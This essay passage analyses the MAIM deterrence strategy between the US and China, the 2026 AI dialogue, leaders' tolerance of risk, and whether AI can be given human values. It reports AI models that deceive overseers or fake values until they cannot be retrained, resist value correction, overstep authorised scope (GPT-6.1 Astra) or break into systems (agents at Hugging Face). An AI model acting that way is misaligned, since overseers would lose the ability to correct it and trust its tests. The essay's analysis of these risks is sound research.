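Chinese leaders talk about losing control of AI more readily than Trump does. At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control" and for early-warning and emergency-response systems. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) quotes him and collects similar statements going back several years. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations, Zhang Jun, warned that AI could become a "runaway wild horse" and said people must be able to stop it at critical moments. In January 2025 Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang called reckless competition between countries a "gray rhino", a large, obvious danger that everyone ignores.

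Loss of control is one of the two fears behind MAIM, and a government could act on it without believing that AI would let anyone dominate the world. But the officials in MIRI's collection describe a danger shared by all countries and propose laws, monitoring and a role for the United Nations. They don't single out American laboratories or suggest that China might interfere with them. MIRI was looking for signs that China would cooperate, so it would probably have left out a threat even if an official had made one.

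Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than the politicians. Andrew Yao, a computer scientist who helps lead China's AI safety institute, has warned of "existential risks" and of models that deceive people once they become intelligent enough. His colleague Yi Zeng said in April 2026 that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe. Their fears are close to those of Hinton and Bengio.

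Chinese specialists in international security worry mostly about accidents and misunderstandings. The newsletter aisafetychina describes the views of two scholars at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy. One warns that an AI malfunction could be mistaken for a deliberate attack. She thinks a sweeping agreement with the United States is "unrealistic" and prefers narrow projects, such as joint exercises and a way to report incidents. The other, Sun Chenghao, wants other nuclear powers to join the agreement that Xi and President Biden reached in November 2024 to keep nuclear weapons under human control.

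This partly overlaps with MAIM, since Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to talk so that neither mistakes a limited act for the start of a war. But they want rivals to understand one another's threats, whereas the Tsinghua scholars want to prevent a clash that neither government intends. A Chinese strategist who accepted MAIM would presumably also want to discuss which American projects China could not tolerate.

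### Can a danger nobody believes in deter anyone?

Delaney raises a problem that could undermine deterrence. He writes that a larger share of influential people in China than in the United States appear to doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence. This is an impression, not a survey result, and Yao and Zeng show that the doubt is far from universal. If the doubters run policy and are wrong, China could spend years on other designs and be surprised when an American language model reaches superintelligence first.

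A state can be deterred by a threat without believing in the danger that motivates it. Suppose China announced that it would attack any American project that began an intelligence recursion. A president who thought superintelligence was a fantasy would still have to take the threat seriously. He might find it easy to comply, since he would be giving up something he considered worthless. But he would see little difference between the forbidden research and the rest of a profitable industry, so he would probably conclude that China was trying to cripple American technology companies.

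Making the threat is different, because a government won't risk a war over something it doesn't expect to happen (section 2). In the invented example in section 6, a cyberattack prevents 200 units of harm if the project would otherwise succeed, and causes an expected 100 units itself. The attack is therefore worthwhile only if the rival thinks the project is more likely than not to succeed.

Wildeford and Delaney make a similar point without numbers, arguing that leaders would have to accept the idea of superintelligence with very high confidence, not merely as a possibility. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that many American national security analysts already understand the argument, and that we should assume Chinese analysts do too. That may be true, but analysts don't order attacks, and an intelligence officer can write an excellent paper on intelligence recursion and still fail to persuade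 a leader who has heard many predictions about AI.

MAIM works worst when the leading state believes in superintelligence and the state behind it doesn't. The leader then has strong reason to race, and the follower sees no reason to threaten it. If the follower changes its mind late, it has to set red lines and make threats in a hurry, when the leader may be close to finishing and least willing to stop.

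### The US-China dialogue of 2026

Washington and Beijing resumed official talks on AI risks in 2026, having held none since May 2024 (Xiao, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026). When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed to restart them (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). Officials from both countries discussed AI in September during trade consultations (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents.

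The dialogue's name is misleading and doesn't show that the two governments are discussing the kind of AI that MAIM is about. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes official texts in which the White House calls it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government calls it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", though both describe its purpose in almost the same words. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*, the Chinese foreign ministry said politely that it respected the American wording.

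Their stated aims are more modest. In May, Bessent said that the talks would try to keep powerful models away from non-state actors. Quartz (2026) reported in July that China wanted technical rather than political discussions. Business Standard reports that by November Bessent expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Hendrycks had expected the United States and China to cooperate against terrorists whatever happened between them, so the aim of keeping models from non-state actors fits his wider strategy. But comparing test methods is much less intrusive than letting a rival's inspectors into a datacentre, and neither government has offered to limit its own most advanced projects.

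The incident channel is more relevant to MAIM. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says that an AI agent breaking into computers in the other country would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to make its companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

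A working channel could make an accident like the Hugging Face break-in less likely to cause a crisis. American officials could use it to tell Beijing quickly that no government had ordered the break-in (section 6), though Beijing would still have to believe them. The channel would do less to reveal a dangerous project, because a company whose intelligence recursion was going to plan would have no incident to report.

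The governments had promised another exchange by November, and Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). It is unclear whether officials also held a separate session of the new dialogue.

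It is also unclear how much the presidents agreed on. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that they accepted "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, and that Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without going into a definition. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that the two sides announced no major breakthrough, though they pledged greater cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account. The White House had not published its own account by the following day, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026). Until an official text appears, it would be unwise to draw strong conclusions from the reported guardrails.

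Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the limited results of the September summit may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He argues that China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up. A government that expects to catch up has less reason to sabotage the leader or to accept limits that would keep it in second place.

### Why have there been no open threats?

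In April 2025 MIRI asked why no threats or sabotage aimed at stopping AI progress were yet visible, apart from export controls, and left the question for others to answer.

It may have been too early for governments to act. No developer has announced a full intelligence recursion, so no government has had to respond to one. Hendrycks told Frazier and colleagues that he was describing where the world might be later. This explains the lack of attacks better than the lack of warnings, because a deterrent threat has to come before the forbidden act, ideally long before, so that the rival can change its plans. The United States, for example, has hinted that it might defend Taiwan even though China has not launched an invasion.

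The activity may also be covert, since intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it (section 6). In 2026 a White House memo accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The reader who defended the paper under Wildeford and Delaney's article thought that stealing a model was arguably a maiming attack, because it narrows the gap between rivals, though a company that wants to catch up would steal for purely commercial reasons. Governments could also be exchanging private warnings. But sabotage can't deter a victim who doesn't know about it. A hidden campaign would support the prediction that states will sabotage one another much more than the claim that they already deter one another.

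Or the leaders may not believe that superintelligence is close or dangerous enough to justify threatening anyone. China's behaviour in November 2026 suggests this may be so. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington tightened its chip controls, and the Chinese commerce ministry promptly warned of countermeasures. Beijing is therefore willing to threaten the United States publicly over AI, but it did so over its own access to chips, which it needs now and which would matter even if superintelligence never arrived.

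Disbelief seems to fit the record best, especially in the United States, where officials and companies advertise ambitions that MAIM would give them reason to conceal. This explanation is hard to separate from the first, since leaders may doubt the danger because it still looks remote. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that people do not yet widely see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect this to change as national security experts grasp what the technology could do.

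Delaney puts the chance of the change at about 25 per cent. He multiplies three estimates: a 70 per cent chance that China will expect a lone American superintelligence to disempower it (section 3), a 60 per cent chance that China will attack effectively enough to delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Even if China were certain to believe in the danger, the figure would rise only to 36 per cent, because Chinese leaders might still fear a war and American leaders might still refuse to yield. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, and other people could reasonably choose quite different ones. But Delaney takes the argument for MAIM seriously, and even he thinks that the arrangement Hendrycks and colleagues described as already existing will probably never come about.

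## Do leaders value survival as much as the strategy assumes?

Even if leaders came to take superintelligence seriously, MAIM would depend on what they wanted and how much danger they would accept to get it. Hendrycks and colleagues write that MAIM, like mutual assured destruction, requires that only "rational actors" have destabilising AI. They mainly have rogue regimes and extremists in mind, and they propose stopping smugglers from supplying them with AI chips.

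MAIM needs leaders to be rational and to put survival ahead of dominance. A leader who put dominance first might weigh the costs and benefits rationally and still knowingly risk catastrophe for a chance to win. And the standoff can end as intended only if leaders are willing to share the benefits of a superintelligence with their rivals. Keeping chips from terrorists doesn't make American or Chinese leaders any more likely to put survival first or to share those benefits.

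### How much risk would a leader accept?

*Superintelligence Strategy* itself contains evidence that leaders may not put survival first. It cites the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to communism was worse than risking nuclear war. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that officials in an AI race might similarly tolerate a "double-digit risk" of losing control if the alternative were falling behind.

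Such officials could be rational. In the invented example from section 2, domination by a rival does a country 80 units of harm and a loss of control does it 100. Suppose a leader expects his rival to build a superintelligence, and keep control of it, unless he builds one first. Holding back would then bring 80 units of harm. If he is sure he would win a race, the expected harm from racing is 100 units multiplied by the chance of losing control, so he prefers to race at any risk below 80 per cent. If he thought domination would do only 5 units of harm, he would accept a risk of no more than 5 per cent.

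A leader has even more reason to race if he thinks his rival would run the same risk of losing control. Holding back then protects nobody from that danger, so he prefers to race however high the risk is. MAIM is meant to change this by giving him a way to stop the rival's project without racing.

The more a government fears domination by a rival, the more believable its threat of sabotage (section 6), but also the more danger it will accept to win the race. MAIM therefore depends on leaders who are frightened enough to attack a nuclear power's AI project but not frightened enough to gamble on racing ahead with their own. That combination is plausible if a covert cyberattack could stop the rival's project, because a cyberattack risks much less than a race, but it is harder to imagine if only missiles would work.

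Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does. A country scores 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races. Both therefore race and score 2, although each would score 3 if neither raced. They reject this ranking because racing makes catastrophe more likely even for the probable winner. A leader who agreed would prefer joint restraint to racing alone, and might race only if nearly certain that the rival would. They think leaders have no good reason to be that certain, partly because a country's own choices influence whether its rivals race.

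### Compton's limit

Hendrycks and colleagues contrast a double-digit risk of losing control with the caution of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb. In their account, after the defeat of Nazi Germany, the scientists feared that the bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Robert Oppenheimer asked Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, how much risk was acceptable. Compton said three in a million, and the test went ahead after calculations put the danger below that. A 10 per cent risk would be more than 30,000 times Compton's limit. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to stay near that limit.

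The history is less certain than this suggests. The figure comes from an interview Compton gave to the writer Pearl Buck in 1959, 14 years after the test. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* gives his limit as three in a million. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, reports the odds as slightly less than one in three million, about a ninth of that. When the physicist H. C. Dudley repeated the three-in-a-million figure in the 1970s, Hans Bethe, who had worked on the bomb, denied that such a probability had ever existed. According to Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, he wrote that ignition was "simply impossible".

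Compton's limit also cannot show how cautious people become once a race is over, because he and Oppenheimer discussed the danger in 1942, when Germany was far from defeated. According to Nautilus, they felt they had to press ahead because German scientists might be building a bomb, and they tried to quantify the risk as they went.

More encouragingly, Buck's account, if accurate, may show that a scientist could set a very strict limit on risk during a race with Hitler. She quoted Compton as saying that it would be better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity, the reverse of "Better dead than Red". But Compton never had to act on the limit, because the calculated risk was well below it. Nobody knows whether he would have stopped the project, or been able to, if the calculations had shown a risk of one in a thousand.

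Later nuclear tests suggest less caution. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes a 2017 report, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, which found that nuclear programme leaders tested weapons without being confident about the effects on the atmosphere. They had not imagined the danger of fallout from thermonuclear weapons, and worried more that deterrence might fail.

AI developers would also find a numerical limit much harder to apply. The physicists could calculate whether the air would burn, but developers have no comparable theory for calculating the chance of losing control of an AI. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves describe much AI research as "atheoretical tinkering". A leader who wanted to race could probably find an expert whose estimate suited him.

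### Caution and fear

MIRI thinks that leaders' attitudes to risk could either strengthen MAIM or make it fail. Governments, like people, often dislike risk. A government that expected sabotage to ruin a huge investment or start a wider conflict might hold back even when the gains from going ahead would, on average, outweigh the losses.

Caution strengthens deterrence much more when leaders fear punishment, such as a wider conflict, than when they fear losing some datacentres. In section 6, a government that would gain 1,000 units from success and lose 50 from failure held back only if sabotage worked about 95 per cent of the time. If its leaders counted every loss double, the figure would fall only to 91 per cent, because the investment is so small compared with the possible gain. Adding 300 units of expected punishment lowered the original figure to 67 per cent, and counting losses double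 would lower it further, to 36 per cent.

Fear of a rival has the opposite effect. MIRI expects that the novelty of superintelligence could lead governments to take risks they would normally refuse, especially if they sensed a crisis coming. Leaders know very little about how fast AI will advance, how much progress dominance requires, or whether sabotage would work. Some would respond to that uncertainty with caution, while others would assume the worst about their rival and act first. Mazarr's account of Japan in 1941 (section 1) shows that leaders can talk themselves into a desperate gamble when they believe every alternative leads to ruin.

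A government might also gamble without deciding to. Private companies do most of the leading American AI research, and MIRI suggests that officials may let them continue because they fear that intervening would spoil the country's chance of winning. To deter a government in that position, a rival would have to persuade it to stop its own companies, which is harder than persuading it not to start a project.

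Both countries are also dissatisfied with their positions. MIRI says that China clearly intends to use science and technology to match or surpass the United States, while the United States has reasons to use AI to defend Western values against a rising China. It concludes that deterrence between two such powers would be "highly unstable", which seems too strong. During the Cold War, neither superpower would accept an inferior position (section 1), yet neither attacked the other. A dissatisfied government has more reason to test a threat, so the threat has to be stronger, but deterrence is still possible.

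### Deterring imperfect leaders

Defenders of deterrence can point out that the leaders it was meant to deter have never been ideal. Even MIRI, which criticizes MAIM, asks only that a deterred state weigh costs at all (section 1). Stalin's Soviet Union and Mao's China were deeply hostile to the United States, yet neither used a nuclear weapon. Hendrycks and colleagues add that the United States cooperated with both countries on nuclear, chemical and biological arms out of self-preservation. After the Soviet Union collapsed, American money helped Russia secure its dangerous materials.

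This record is good evidence that hostile leaders consider what they could lose. It is weaker evidence that they would put survival first in an AI race, because the choice is much less stark than in nuclear war. A leader who launches missiles at a nuclear power can expect to lose his cities, while one who starts an AI project may lose only the project, and he can tell himself that his own scientists will keep control. So a leader who would never start a nuclear war might still start an intelligence recursion.

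In the Cuban missile crisis, leaders ran a grave risk of war before pulling back. Kennedy later said that the odds of war had seemed to him between one in three and even, yet he accepted them to get Soviet missiles out of Cuba. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think that the United States or China might likewise risk nuclear war to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself. But they add that leaders with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely and also leave those leaders careless about losing control.

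Rendall and colleagues warn that the absence of nuclear war has made governments complacent. They consider it statistically almost certain that nuclear deterrence will eventually fail. The record so far is only modestly reassuring, because deterrence with a 1 per cent chance of failing each year would still have a 45 per cent chance of lasting 80 years. MAIM, by contrast, has to hold only for some years (section 2). With the same annual risk, it would have a 90 per cent chance of lasting a decade, but at 5 per cent a year the chance would fall to 60 per cent.

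Tabletop exercises offer a little more evidence. In those that MIRI's essay describes (section 5), players representing the United States and China kept developing AI despite sabotage, which suggests a high tolerance for risk. But people may take more risks in a game than in office, and MIRI does not give the number of games or players.

*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) reports a more systematic experiment in which AI models played 21 simulated nuclear crises. They chose actions from a numbered ladder, where 125 marked the start of nuclear signalling, 950 was a final nuclear warning, and negative numbers meant accommodating the opponent. No model chose a negative number, and when models de-escalated, they only became less aggressive. The median peak for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 175 in open-ended games but 900 in games with a deadline, while Claude's was around 850 in both. The players were language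 models and the crises were not about AI, so the results are weak evidence of how presidents would behave in an AI race. They would matter more if leaders started asking such models for advice in a crisis, particularly one in which a rival's superintelligence seemed only weeks away.

### Whose survival?

Leaders also have to survive politically. Wildeford and Delaney note that an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat to sabotage AI projects might look weak, and opponents could accuse him of giving in to blackmail. This political risk might prevent a settlement even if one were in the country's interest. Public anti-war feeling could instead lead a government to settle when it should not.

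Kennedy dealt with a similar problem in 1962 by hiding part of the bargain. He agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey on condition that the Soviet Union kept the promise secret. A president would find it harder to hide a halt to leading AI projects, because thousands of employees and investors would notice. But he could try to disguise the reason by saying that he was slowing down for safety, as Delaney suggests (section 7).

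A regime's survival is also different from a nation's. Wildeford and Delaney expect China's leaders to think that American domination would be bad for China, "or at least a flourishing CCP regime" (the Chinese Communist Party). The party might lose power under American domination even if most Chinese people survived. Its leaders could therefore have a reason to risk the country's survival to stay in power. This would make a Chinese threat of sabotage more believable, but also make China more likely to race to build superintelligence. Concern for the regime could also encourage caution, because an AI that escaped the party's control would threaten its rule as surely as an American AI would.

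American leaders could have private motives as well. Rendall and colleagues point out that an American monopoly on superintelligence could empower dictators at home. A president attracted by that prospect might want the project to succeed even if most Americans would be worse off.

Some people do not put human survival first. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Rich Sutton, who wrote a well-known AI textbook and has said that "succession to AI is inevitable" and that "we should not resist" it. They see a security problem, because an employee with such views might release a powerful model. Such views also weaken one source of restraint, since someone who welcomes replacement by AI has no reason to fear losing control. Sabotage could still stop that person's project, because it can ruin a training run regardless of the developer's beliefs.

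Rendall and colleagues describe a "unilateralist's curse", in which the least cautious actor determines the outcome. If ten projects could each start an intelligence recursion, and each independently had a 5 per cent chance of being reckless enough to do it, there would be about a 40 per cent chance that at least one did. Under MAIM, one alarmed rival may also be enough to stop a project. The result could therefore depend on the most reckless developer and the most frightened government, even if everyone else was sensible.

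### Would shared wealth bring détente?

The authors hope that leaders who have grown rich from AI will see more to gain from trade than from conflict, and will eventually develop superintelligence together (section 2). Rendall and colleagues agree that rapid growth might ease tensions, encourage liberal reforms and largely remove scarcity as a cause of conflict. But they add that analysts since Thucydides have blamed wars on uneven growth, because it shifts the balance of power.

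Suppose one country's economy is size 100 and its rival's is 80. If AI multiplies the first by five and the second by three, they grow to 500 and 240. The rival is three times as rich, but its economy has gone from 80 per cent of the leader's size to 48 per cent. A government that cares mainly about living standards would be delighted, while one that cares mainly about relative power would be alarmed. Hendrycks and colleagues assume elsewhere in their paper that states try to preserve their relative power, which makes their hope of détente harder to justify.

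Barnett and Scher warn that the United States and China might also rush recklessly to superintelligence for economic reasons, even if they could credibly promise not to seek a decisive advantage over each other. Better relations might make this more likely if they led each government to relax its threat of sabotage while the profits from faster AI kept growing.

Any agreement to share the benefits would have to hold even after one partner no longer needed the others. Hendrycks and colleagues recognize this problem within countries, where a government could hand out the wealth from automation and later withhold it. They suggest giving each citizen a key to a portion of the country's computing power, which only that citizen could activate or lease out. For relations between countries, they mention "negotiated benefit-sharing" but do not explain what would make the strongest partner keep the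 deal. Rendall and colleagues raise the possibility that advanced AI could help states make binding commitments, which would be useful if that ability came before superintelligence. An arrangement like the citizens' keys might also work between governments. If each partner controlled some of the chips that a joint project needed, it could switch them off when its share of the benefits stopped arriving, at least until the others had built enough chips to manage without it.

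## Can AI systems be given human values, and whose?

If rival governments agreed to build a superintelligence together, they would have to decide what it should value and then make it value that. Hendrycks and colleagues sound confident about the second step, writing that with current techniques "we can control AIs to have 'human values'". They suggest taking those values from a citizens' assembly. Organisers choose its members by lot so that it resembles the wider population, and the members discuss a question before they vote. An American assembly would vote on its preferred policies, and developers would train American AIs to match those votes and generalise from them. Developers would update the AIs regularly as public values changed.

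### The claim and its limits

The paper relies on two kinds of technique. Output control rewards a model for behaviour people want and penalises behaviour they don't. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that this may be superficial, like teaching a psychopath to lie better to a parole board. In representation control, researchers look for the patterns of internal activity that accompany, say, dishonesty, and alter those patterns or the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training). The paper says the two together provide "reasonable though imperfect controls" over current AIs, if developers apply them thoroughly throughout development.

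That is weaker than the sentence about human values, and the authors are even more cautious about an intelligence recursion, in which a population of AIs keeps changing. They call attempting one "currently ill-advised". If one were attempted, they would add "boxing", which cuts the AIs off from outside networks, and monitoring, which includes lie detectors that probe a model's internal activity. People would review the work as a last check, but this would slow the project to human speed. The safeguards would have to improve as quickly as the AIs, so AIs would have to do much of the research on them.

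The paper's closing FAQ seems to contradict the assembly proposal. It says "We do not need to embed ethics into AI", because morality is too ambiguous and incomplete to guide action. Instead, AIs should follow three duties borrowed from law: take reasonable care not to cause legally relevant harm, never tell outright lies, and act loyally towards their principal, the person or organisation they work for. Within those limits, customers and the market would shape what each AI is like.

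One can partly reconcile the duties with the assembly's votes by treating the duties as a minimum and the votes as a guide to everything above it. But if an assembly votes against mass surveillance and a government lawfully orders its AI to set it up anyway, the duty of loyalty conflicts with the vote, and the authors leave open which should win. Applying the duties also requires some ethical judgment. Courts have spent centuries working out what reasonable care requires of people, but they have never had to decide what it requires of a system that could reorganise an economy.

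### Measuring a model's preferences

The main evidence for the proposal comes from *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025), whose authors include Hendrycks and Khoja. The researchers gave 23 language models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth, and asked which they would prefer. The models could answer only "A" or "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times, and they swapped the order of the options because a model with no preference often picks "A" every time.

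"Values" in this study are therefore patterns in a model's answers. The researchers call the pattern coherent if the model has a preference between most pairs and doesn't contradict itself, so that if it prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, it also prefers *x* to *z*. Anyone can then summarise the preferences by giving each outcome a number, its utility, with the higher number winning. Because real answers vary, the researchers gave each outcome an average utility, *μ*, and a variance, *σ*², and modelled the chance of choosing *x* over *y* as

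P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns the gap between two utilities into a probability. Equal utilities give a probability of 50 per cent, and a gap as large as the square-root term gives 84 per cent. The better this formula predicts a model's answers, the more coherent the model's preferences are.

Larger models were more coherent. Fewer than 1 per cent of sampled triples of outcomes formed a contradictory loop in the largest models. These models chose their highest-utility option more than 60 per cent of the time when answering open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire.

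The fitted utilities implied that GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues calculated these exchange rates from curves fitted to many separate choices, and did not observe the model making any such trade. They note that the model may deny such preferences when asked directly.

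### An assembly without people

Mazeika and colleagues then tried to replace a model's preferences with those of a simulated citizens' assembly, in which a language model, Llama 3.3 70B, played all the citizens. For each question, the researchers drew six profiles from US census data, including age, occupation, income and state, and randomly made each citizen a Democrat or a Republican. The model voted in character as each one. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, to reproduce the votes. If four of the six citizens chose A, the training pushed the smaller model towards choosing A two-thirds of the time.

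On 2,550 questions not used in training, the small model's agreement with the majority rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent, which removed about two-thirds of the disagreements. Its political bias also visibly fell. This is good evidence that developers can substantially change a model's stated preferences with little training.

The simulation is much weaker evidence about citizens' assemblies. The simulated citizens voted without any discussion, which is what distinguishes an assembly from an opinion poll. The researchers instructed the Democrats not to assume far-left views and the Republicans not to assume moderate ones, so the researchers' picture of the two parties influenced the votes. Six citizens is also a small panel. If 60 per cent of the population prefers A, six people chosen at random will produce a majority for A only 54 per cent of the time, tie 28 per cent of the time and back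 B the remaining 18 per cent.

The test was also fairly easy. The researchers made all 12,746 questions by pairing 373 outcomes, so each outcome appeared in about 68 questions on average. The small model had probably seen almost every outcome in the test during training, paired with something else. The training worked on the model's answers, so it was closer to output control, the method that Hendrycks and colleagues suspect is superficial. Mazeika and colleagues leave representation control to future work, so the experiment did not test the combination that the claim about human values depends on.

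### Do a model's values stay the same?

Mazeika and colleagues found that the preferences stayed largely the same despite translation, rewording and long stretches of irrelevant software code. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) varied the task instead. Five models chose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all.

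The broad order of the 50 outcomes hardly changed between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96 between rankings. But on average about 61 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two tasks, and for a typical pair of outcomes the highest exchange rate was about two and a half times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing the death of one person for six of the seven world regions where that person might live. It did so for two regions when writing a video script, and for none in the other three conditions.

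Some of this variation may be harmless. People also express different attitudes in an essay and on social media, and Trhlik and colleagues cannot tell whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. Even so, an inspector who tests an AI in one setting may learn little about its choices in another. Claude, the frontier model in the study, was the most sensitive to the task, and the smallest model was the least. Five models are too few to establish a trend, but the result gives little reason to hope that values become more fixed as models improve.

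A further problem with using a model to play citizens is that its judgements of people's preferences may be inconsistent. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to judge other people's preferences. If a model estimates that someone would pay $30 for one item and $20 for another, it should also estimate that $10 would compensate them for getting the second instead of the first. The answers were so inconsistent that no single utility function could faithfully summarise them. A simulated citizen's vote is the same sort of judgement, so an assembly of real people would be a safer source.

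*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites research by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell showing that scores for models' cultural values are unstable when the wording or format changes. It also cites evidence that combining many pairwise choices gives more reliable rankings than asking a model for ratings directly, which supports the way Mazeika and colleagues asked their questions.

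A consistent ranking may still have little effect on what a model does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) describes an experiment in which models learned that good work would bring about either an outcome they ranked highly or one they ranked low. Other language models, judging blind, found the work no better when the preferred outcome was at stake. Plain instructions about effort changed the quality in 25 of 28 combinations of model and task. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) is more encouraging about measuring preferences. It found that preferences inferred from models' choices under uncertainty described their later actions "substantially better" than the preferences they stated. Mazeika and colleagues relied mainly on stated preferences, so the rise to 90.6 per cent is better evidence of how the retrained model answers questions than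 of how it would act.

OpenAI's experience with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it shelved in September 2026 (section 4), is a more practical test. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. Staying within limits is a more basic requirement than sharing an assembly's values, and a leading developer had not been able to train a model to do it reliably. Two months earlier, agents that OpenAI was testing had probably broken into Hugging Face (section 6). Neither case proves that training left hidden values in place, because a model can overstep either because it has aims of its own or because it misjudges its instructions. OpenAI also deserves credit for finding the problem with Astra before release and holding the model back.

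### Would the training survive superintelligence?

Developers can correct a chatbot that misbehaves and try again. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence would not allow a second attempt. In his review of the book, Adler explains the argument by comparison with a mission to Mars. Engineers can only approximate the conditions that matter until the spacecraft enters the Martian atmosphere. They do have precise methods for steering it, whereas AI companies are "practicing alchemy" when they aim their systems at particular goals.

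No one has tested how a superintelligence would behave once it had enough power to ignore its makers. An AI with other aims would have good reason to give the assembly's answers while its developers could still retrain it, and if it did, it would pass the same tests as an AI that shared the assembly's values. Representation control is supposed to help by looking at what happens inside the model, but researchers would have to know which internal patterns to look for in a system much more capable than any they had studied.

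A recursion adds the danger that values change from one generation of AI to the next. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* summarises MIRI's long-standing view that rapid self-improvement would warp any programmed values beyond recognition. Even if each generation permanently lost just 1 per cent of the previous one's values, only about 61 per cent of the original values would remain after 50 generations. People could catch some of the drift by checking each generation, which is a reason to prefer a slow recursion to a race.

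Asterisk dates MIRI's basic story mostly to the years 2005 to 2008, well before modern language models. As Mazeika and colleagues point out, those models learned a lot of common-sense knowledge about human norms from text, and many researchers concluded that teaching values had become less of a problem. That knowledge makes it easier to tell an AI what people want, but it doesn't guarantee that the AI will act on it, just as people can know a norm and still break it.

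Using AIs to improve the safeguards creates a circular problem, which *If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies, another semi-outsider review* calls "who aligns the aligner". If people can't verify the values of the AIs being trained, they probably can't verify those of the AIs doing the safety research either. Hendrycks and colleagues would answer that no single layer has to be perfect, and that nobody should attempt a recursion yet. This is a fair defence of the standoff, since they want to deter a race partly because nobody knows how to control one. But it does not show that the methods will be ready when the standoff is supposed to end.

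The promised regular updates may also become harder to make. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their own deeply held preferences had been reversed, though they add that this does not show present models actively resisting changes to their values. If an assembly changed its mind about something important, the AI would need to accept the correction, and an AI powerful enough to refuse might prefer to keep the values set by the earlier vote.

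### Whose assembly?

Even if developers could give an AI any values, someone would have to choose them. Ordinary people can take part in that choice. *Alignment Assemblies*, from the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, describes a project in which a thousand representative Americans helped write a constitution, or set of principles, for an AI, and Anthropic trained a model on it. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to saying what a society values and how much risk it will accept for the sake of those values. The public's view of risk matters here because leaders in a race may accept far more risk than their citizens would (section 8).

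An American assembly would not reassure China, whose leaders would presumably want different values in a superintelligence and might not want a vote to decide them. AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI* describes the view that whichever country gains a decisive lead will spread its values around the world. The article expresses doubt that either country will gain such a lead. But if one did, an assembly there could end up choosing values for everyone else.

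Today's models from different countries differ less than one might expect. Mazeika and colleagues found that models' preferences became more alike as the models grew more capable, and they suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. When Trhlik and colleagues asked subjective questions about countries, such as which has cooler people, the French, Chinese and Claude models all tended to favour the Global South. However, nobody deliberately chose these values, and the purpose of an assembly is to replace them.

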